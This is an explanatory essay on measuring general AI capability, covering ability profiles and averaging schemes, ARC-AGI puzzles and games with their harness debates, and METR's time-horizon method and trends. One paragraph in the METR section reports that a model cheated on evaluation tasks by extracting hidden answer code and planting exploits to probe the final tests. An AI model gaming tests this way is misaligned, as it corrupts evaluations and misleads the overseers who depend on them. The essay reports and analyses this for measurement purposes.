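Some people have a profile a little like GPT-5's. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy, and afterward Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events. His IQ was still above average and he could hold a conversation, but he depended on others for care for the rest of his life. Most people would call him intelligent, but few employers would have given him a complicated job.

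### What an average hides

An AI system that was perfect at nine of the ten abilities but stored no long-term memories would score 90%. A system that scored 90% on all ten would get the same total, although it would be far better at any job that lasts longer than a day. *A Definition of AGI* warns that the total can be misleading in this way and recommends publishing the score for each ability next to it.

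Another option is to replace the ordinary average with one that punishes weak abilities. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of 1/score. A stricter rule uses only the lowest score. If a system has 100% on nine abilities, they give these results:

| Score on the tenth ability | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
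|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines these approaches with the generalized mean:

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores, and *p* controls how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones. Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average and −1 gives the harmonic mean. As *p* approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* becomes very negative it approaches the lowest score. Fourati calculates *M*(*p*) for values of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%. (His ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58%, a point above the published figure.)

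The 24% depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth of a full score. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If he had used 1% instead, the geometric mean would be about 39% and his overall measure about 36%. No grader could tell a memory score of one millionth from one of 1%, so the difference between 24% and 36% doesn't reflect anything about GPT-5.

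The measure also rises sharply when a system goes from having none of an ability to having a little. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average would be only 3 points higher, but his measure would jump from 24% to about 55%. That jump may be right if a little memory makes a system much more useful, but evidence from actual work is needed to show that it does.

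As support, Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles on which versions of the model scored roughly 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5 would have scored higher if the designers had made the puzzles easier.

His better argument is that a complex system is often only as good as its weakest part. Hendrycks and his co-authors make a similar point with an engine analogy. But a weak ability limits a system only on tasks that need it. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics despite lacking long-term memory. Memory matters a great deal for managing a building project, but hardly at all for translating one page. A strict geometric mean would also have given Molaison a score of zero, the same as an object with no cognitive abilities.

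### Google DeepMind's profile

Burnell and colleagues do not calculate an average, so they do not have to choose between types of average. They list eight basic abilities: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, resisting impulses and switching approach). They add problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the basic abilities.

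The list draws on brain imaging and studies of patients as well as test scores, and it differs quite a lot from the CHC version. Mathematics no longer has its own category. Speed isn't on the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, although the researchers want testers to measure it on every task. Memory includes the ability to forget outdated information.

Testing would have three stages. First, the AI system takes several tests of each ability. The questions stay private, and an independent group checks both the tests and the results. The tests vary in format and difficulty, because a system might do well on multiple-choice questions and badly on open ones. Next, a large representative sample of adults who finished secondary school takes the same tests under the same conditions. Finally, researchers calculate the percentage of these adults that the system beats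 on each ability. For example, a system that beats 620 of 1,000 adults on memory is at the 62nd percentile.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median on any ability would probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten abilities would probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions. They use the 99th percentile rather than the best person's score because that score depends too much on who is in the sample.

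Few people are likely to score above the median on all ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would. If the scores followed a bell curve and every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, about 9% would. A system that scored above the median on all ten would therefore be more consistently good than most people in the sample, even if it never beat more than 51% of them on any single ability.

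A profile can reveal a serious weakness that a total can hide, and one such weakness can be enough to show that a system lacks human generality. But a profile doesn't measure how far a system is from general AI, and Burnell and colleagues name no percentile at which a system would qualify. Percentiles also can't show how far a system exceeds people. A program that does arithmetic slightly better than everyone in the sample gets the same result as one that does it a million times faster.

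### A contest to fill the gaps

The framework came without results for any AI system, because good private tests didn't exist for much of the list. Burnell and colleagues therefore launched a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants could submit tests from March 17 to April 16, 2026.

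The winners were announced on June 1, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. One of the four $25,000 grand prizes went to GAUGE, Eros GenAI's test of whether models recognize their own uncertainty. Commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that another winning entry was obviously written by AI. The article treats this as evidence that the judging failed, but it relies on the complaints and doesn't examine the test itself, which could be sound even if AI wrote it.

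Turn Bench, which won a prize for testing executive functions, uses simple games that change partway through, as zxsimon explains in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In one group of games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them. Then the goal changes, and the player may need a new plan. Claude Haiku, a small model, spent five days building a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake but kept building, writing "I must finish what I started".

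This looks like a failure of flexibility, the ability the game is meant to test. But other models lost because they reasoned badly at the start, so the score mixes at least two abilities. The human comparison is also far from a representative sample. Only five people tried the other group of games, simple battles with hidden rules, and they found these games trivial.

Metacognition is hard to test because a model that says it is 80% confident may just be producing a number that sounds right. zxsimon's solution is to make the model bet. If it wins $1 for a correct answer, loses $3 for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining, it should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. Its choices then show how confident it is, if it understands the bet and tries to win as much as possible.

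### Are tests for people valid for machines?

Abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits backwards is also somewhat more likely to be able to follow a complicated argument. A language model can read the digits from its input, so its success is little evidence of any other ability. Even closely related abilities can differ. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for working memory with text but no points for working memory with sound.

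The same test can measure different abilities in people and machines. Raven's Progressive Matrices is a set of picture puzzles that psychologists use to test reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models did worse than most people when shown the pictures. When the same puzzles were described in words, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people, so the picture version had mostly measured how well the models could see.

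There is also little reason to ask people the same easy question several times, but doing so can be revealing with AI. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 simple questions. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) presents it as a test of reliability. In the results Kelly and colleagues published, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

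The designers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at easy things. It is still good evidence that models' abilities remain uneven. Google is also looking for tasks that leading models still fail, and offered $50,000 for them in a three-week contest, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

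Both frameworks partly answer the objection. *A Definition of AGI* tests many narrow abilities directly instead of inferring them from one another. If a model can't keep a musical beat, it loses the point for rhythm, however good it is at recognizing speech. To guard against memorized answers, the co-authors recommend rewording questions and using similar but new ones. They also say that solving a particular set of examples doesn't prove a system has the ability.

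Burnell and colleagues agree that some human abilities may not matter for machines, and that machines have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. They call their list a starting point. They defend it by arguing that it describes what a system can do, regardless of mechanism, and that a system that can't plan or understand people will fail at some things people do.

These replies work better for low scores than for high ones. A system that fails well-designed planning tests in several formats probably has a problem with planning. We learn less if it passes them all, because we can't assume that its untested abilities are equally good. Models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, partly because larger training runs improve most of them, but GPT-5's profile shows how large the exceptions can be. Todd expects that even 100% on all ten CHC abilities wouldn't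 be enough for general AI, since some missing abilities will be hard to turn into a test.

Decades of research connect people's test scores with their success at work. zxsimon points out that little comparable evidence exists for language models, and admits that Turn Bench doesn't provide it. Researchers could start gathering such evidence by giving several dozen AI systems both the ability tests and a range of real jobs. If the profiles are valid, systems with poor memory scores should do worse on projects that last weeks but not on ones that take an hour, and systems with poor social cognition should have trouble getting information from colleagues. If a plain average predicted the results just as well, the ten separate scores would add little.

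## ARC-AGI: learning unfamiliar puzzles and games

*A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, but that score doesn't show how much mathematical training the model needed. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that how much training a system needs to learn a skill matters more than how well it scores. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience.

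His reason is that developers can make a system skilled at any task they know about in advance, either by building in expert knowledge or by having it practice a huge amount, as AlphaZero did with chess. If one person plays bridge well after ten evenings and another after ten years, the first seems to be the better learner, unless that person already knew a very similar game.

In simplified form, Chollet's score for reaching a given level of skill at one task is:

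generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how much the task differs from what the system has practised. If the difficulty is 12 units, a system with 2 units of prior knowledge that needs 4 units of experience scores 2, while one that needs 58 units of experience scores 0.2. A system's intelligence is its average score over a range of tasks.

Nobody can apply the full formula directly, because Chollet defines its terms by the length of the shortest possible computer program, which no general method can calculate. So he designed a test that requires little prior knowledge and allows little practice.

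### Two sets of grid puzzles

That test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood and which includes the ideas of an object and of symmetry. Every puzzle has its own rule and the test puzzles are private, so memorizing answers shouldn't help.

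Language models did badly on ARC-AGI for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. (The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, runs the tests.) In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

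ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules and take a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The winner of that year's contest scored 24%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Reasoning models really are better at such puzzles, but developers may also have raised their scores in the way Chollet described. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation explains that a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The foundation suspects that something like this happened, on purpose or not. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC-AGI uses, although the prompt hadn't mentioned them.

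A result from December 2026 also supports Chollet's point. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. GPT-5, which is far larger and useful for more tasks, had scored at most about half that.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. Each has at least six levels and appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

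Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. At launch, AI models were told in their prompt only that they were playing a game, that their goal was to win, and how to enter a move. The games contain no words or numbers, and the designers avoided cultural hints such as green for "go". They identify each game by a four-character code because a name might give away the goal.

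A player might start by pressing a key and seeing a blue square move left, which suggests that the blue square is the player's piece. Moving it into a red block might push the block, destroy it or lose the player a life. The first level is easy enough that the player will probably finish it and see what winning looks like. Later levels combine the rules from earlier ones, so a player who got through by luck is likely to get stuck. The designers tried to exclude any level that random moves would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, except for the opening levels.

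### Comparing actions with people's

A system's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs, compared with people playing the same game for the first time. ARC Prize tested almost 500 members of the public in San Francisco, usually about ten per game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. If an even number of players finished, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts.

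ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for a level:

level score = (human baseline actions / AI actions)²

Suppose five people finish a level in 28, 34, 40, 55 and 90 actions, and the baseline is 40. An AI system that takes 50 actions scores (40/50)², or 64%, and one that takes 80 scores 25%. ARC Prize normally stops a system at five times the baseline, which is 200 actions here. Finishing at that point would score only 4%. A system that beats the baseline can get a small bonus on that level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can spend any amount of time thinking between them.

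Squaring the ratio penalizes systems that try things at random until something works. Chollet's definition fits this test better than it fits the earlier ones, because the number of actions directly measures how much experience a system needed.

Later levels carry more weight. In a six-level game the weights are 1 to 6, for a total of 21. Suppose the system matches the baseline on the first three levels, scores 64% on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.64) / 21, or about 41%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

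Systems that play quite differently can therefore get similar scores. A system that finishes every level with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, while one that plays the first three of six levels perfectly and then gets stuck scores 29%.

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one. On the 25 public games, people completed all the levels in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), according to figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. All ten players finished the easiest game, while only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. A score of 100% is well above what a typical person gets, because the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

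### From below 1% to 99.9%

The best models scored below 1% at launch, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows that newer models still scored below 1% two months later. Scores then rose quickly. The table gives results with ARC Prize's own harness and with one that uses the provider's features for preserving the model's reasoning.

| Published (2026) | Model | ARC Prize's own harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
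|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal. ARC Prize tested Astra on the 55 "semi-private" games, which it uses for models that run on their developers' servers. These games are harder than the public ones.

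With the second harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It invented a compact shorthand for each game. In one game, for example, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record that its piece was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Other models also take notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise.

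The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. The benchmark score doesn't include cost, so a model that needs few actions can still be very expensive to run.

### Which of Astra's scores measures the model?

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what Astra could retain between turns. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes and discards its private reasoning after each turn. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps that reasoning and compresses it when the conversation gets too long.

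OpenAI had complained about this in July, in Bigio and Sanders's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). They describe how GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again after every move because it could see its past moves and brief comments, but not its reasoning. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When they retained Sol's reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

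Chollet largely accepted the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he thinks testers should be allowed to use general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for the benchmark. He rules out harnesses that were built to solve the games or that contain knowledge of their format.

This distinction matters because a custom harness can include much of its designers' own problem-solving. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) told existing models to work like physicists. The models did the reasoning, but the researchers had them write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With this method, a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 99% on the public games.

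Such methods don't always carry over to new games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness using three of the public games, and the foundation later tried it on others. In one, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another, Opus scored 0% with or without it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the 99.9% as the score of the model and harness together. It notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting, but 62.7% in the standard harness at the highest. Memory clearly made a large difference, but the adapter contains no strategy for the games. It returns Astra's own earlier thoughts to it, which is hard to describe as outside help.

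The adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer, because the human testers could remember why they had made their last move. The 99.9% score is therefore the better measure of whether Astra can learn these games from about as much experience as a person needs.

The 62.7% result is still useful. ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes, and deciding what to write down is a skill. The standard harness also gives every developer's model the same interface, although The Decoder reports a dispute over whether it gave Claude features that Sol lacked.

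Measuring progress requires comparing models on the same harness. The Next Web notes that the like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, although many people compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. With reasoning preserved, the closest comparison is Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 38.3%, though Sol got its score on the easier public games. Astra therefore scored far higher than Sol with either kind of memory.

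### What near-perfect play shows

Astra's result is strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat patterns from their training data. The games were private and had new rules, which Astra usually worked out faster than the people who finished the games.

ARC Prize nevertheless says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and warned at launch that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove general AI. The games are small and predictable, and each has a definite solution, whereas real work often has no single correct outcome and the same action can have different effects on different days. The games are also designed to take a person at most about 20 minutes, so they can't test learning that persists across days of work.

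Another limitation concerns the denominator of Chollet's formula. The number of actions measures experience within the game, but not the enormous amount of text and practice used to train the model beforehand. Limiting the games to core knowledge reduces the advantage of this training but can't remove it, because a developer could still train a model on millions of invented grid games. ARC Prize made the private games different from the public ones to make such training less useful, but outsiders can't check what OpenAI used to train Astra.

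ARC-AGI-3 may have measured vision as well as learning. *DiG-bench* (2026), a test of discovery in games described in text, reports that people's advantage in efficiency didn't reappear in text imitations of five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. This suggests that some of the early models' trouble came from interpreting grids, although the imitations couldn't reproduce all of the spatial logic, and five games is a small sample. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees that perception was the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 could play some games well from the same grids once it had a suitable harness.

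Cheaper systems have also done well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, using a modified open model on a single graphics card without internet access. The system saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs to files, and its training didn't include the test games. But its design was specific to this contest, so its score is weaker evidence of generality than a similar score from a model that wasn't built for the contest.

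### Is it moving the goalposts?

ARC Prize has replaced its test each time AI has come close to beating it. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, from 2019 until the o3 model. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about 16 months before a model passed 90%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months. When scores on ARC-AGI-2 jumped in late 2025, The Decoder published *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

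Critics can reasonably ask why a low score should be evidence that general AI hasn't arrived if a high score is never evidence that it has. When models were still failing, ARC Prize published its human results and wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." A few months later, even after Astra had beaten the human baseline, the foundation still said general AI hadn't arrived.

Those positions are consistent, since failing at something people find easy reveals a gap, but succeeding at it doesn't rule out other gaps. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the design rule for every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the foundation calls the gap between the two a moving target. On this view, the series exists to find the remaining gaps, and replacing a beaten test is part of the method.

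The series as a whole has an end point, though no single version does. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that general AI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard is appealing because it doesn't depend on a fixed list of tasks that developers can train for, but it is hard to apply. If designers find no new tasks of this kind for a year, there may be none left, or the designers may have run out of ideas or looked only at games on a screen.

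It also doesn't measure how far a model is from general AI. A model that scores 90% on ARC-AGI-2 might score 1% or 60% on the next version, and nobody knows how many more versions there will be. Successive versions have lasted less time, which suggests that the remaining gaps are getting easier to close, but developers have also started paying much more attention to the benchmark.

According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and wants it to test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas. That goal may be harder to reconcile with the original rule that the tasks should be easy for ordinary people. Most people can learn an unfamiliar game in ten minutes, but almost everyone finds it hard to invent something new. If ordinary people also do badly on ARC-AGI-4, a low score won't show that AI lacks an ability most people have.

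## METR's time horizon: how long a task AI can finish

When models beat ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had to start on a new test with a new scale. METR's time horizon puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to finish them. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it finishes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A 2-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not to how long the system can work. AI agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

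### From a stopwatch to a curve

METR begins by timing people. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. In the original March 2025 study, METR paid them extra for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*.

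METR measures the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it successfully. If two people finish in 2 hours and 8 hours, the length is 4 hours (the square root of 2 × 8), so one slow person matters less than in an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

Each task has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

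An AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and software scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to them, which falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two minutes counts as the same step as going from one hour to two hours.

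A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of such tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Twelve hours or 70 minutes?

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was reported to have a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. METR hasn't confirmed this on its page, which as of August had last been updated in May, well before Astra came out. By early March METR had estimated the same 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so someone may have mixed up the two models. But the two numbers are enough to work out a whole curve, whichever model they belong to.

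An 80% success rate means four successes for every failure, so *β* × log₂(720/70) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. Twelve hours is 3.36 doublings of 70 minutes, so *β* is 1.386/3.36, or 0.41. Each time the task length doubles, the odds of success fall by about a third.

A 40-hour task is 1.74 doublings longer than a 12-hour one. The odds of success are e^(−0.41 × 1.74), or about 0.49 successes per failure, which is a 33% chance. The same curve gives the longest task the model could do at other levels of reliability:

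| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 33% | 40 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

A programmer who can quickly test the result and discard bad attempts might be happy with the 12-hour row. Someone who has to trust the result without checking it might need the last row, where the 19-second horizon is too short for most useful work.

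The bottom of the table is extrapolated. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If scoring errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could reach a 99% success rate at any task length.

If horizons double every 3.6 months and the slope stays the same, the 80% horizon will reach 12 hours about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon will reach it more than three years after. Forecasters who agree on the trend can therefore give very different dates for when AI will be able to do a day's work, depending on the success rate they require.

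### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. These are some of its estimates since then, with January 2026 figures for the models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
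| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The January figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228. The change made progress look faster, although the models were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, so the line between them became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the expanded set, compared with 165 days on the old one.

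The starting date affects the doubling time even more. With the new tasks, the doubling time is 196 days if the trend line starts in 2019 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. Horizons would grow by a factor of 3.6 in a year at the first rate and about 17 at the second.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forecasting post about the January revision, put the current pace of growth at about tenfold a year. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used so much of developers' computing budgets that they could no longer increase it as quickly.

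That slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, when METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported from an article in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is again growth of about ten times a year.

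### Running out of long tasks

The range for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, mainly because METR had few tasks hard enough for it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, even though she works at METR. The set had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The curve's position beyond eight hours therefore depends on a few failures.

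The lengths of those tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that it put at eight hours or more. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set.

The obvious solution, adding more long tasks, is expensive. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, measuring them would require tasks twice as long by the time the specialists had finished.

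With so few hard tasks, the statistical details matter more. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). The estimates for earlier models changed less.

METR averages only the successful human attempts, so if one person finishes a task in three hours and three others give up, it counts as a three-hour task. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took the failures into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler also estimated that if METR's timings were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

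The doubling time is much more robust. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because doubling every horizon shifts the line up without making it steeper. A bias that grows with task length could still change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best programmers, those tasks would look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

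Cheating also makes the estimates uncertain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same basic harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check. METR concluded that Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated these runs. Counting them as failures may underrate Sol, which might have solved some of the tasks without cheating, but counting them as successes would credit it with work it didn't do.

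### Tidy tasks and messy jobs

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has complete instructions and a result that a program can check. Tasks like these are also the easiest for developers to use in reinforcement learning. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found a recent speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

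METR has tested some other domains and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. In 2025 it estimated that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. At that ratio, a model with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about 7 to 18 minutes for clicking through websites. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

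Automatic scoring can also overstate what models can do. In another 2025 experiment, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but human reviewers found that none of the passing code was ready to use without more work.

The November update included two tasks that depend on judgment, meant to represent parts of AI research that a program can't easily check. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two tasks are a small sample, but the results are consistent with the low success rates AI has had on some whole projects.

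Agents can do better than their time horizons suggest on long tasks with very clear goals. Cotra points out that by early 2026 agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer), which would have taken a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect. An agent can test a compiler thousands of times and fix whatever fails, but it can't test a choice of research topic this way.

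The professionals METR timed were seeing each task for the first time, so they probably took longer than someone who already knew the project. METR considers the comparison fair because the AI also starts with no background. It therefore advises readers to think of a 2-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. If someone familiar with the code would need only a quarter of the time, a 12-hour horizon covers three hours of that person's work.

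Naam (2026) makes the harshest criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google about work inside the companies. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The gap is probably real, but its size is less certain. Naam estimated the horizons in his comparison from the models' scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, rather than using METR measurements. He also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. Suppose 15% of the requests at a company are impossible for anyone, because a file is missing or the idea was bad. To succeed at 80% of all requests, a model would have to complete 94% of the possible ones. With the slope from the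 earlier example, that alone would cut the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to 7.

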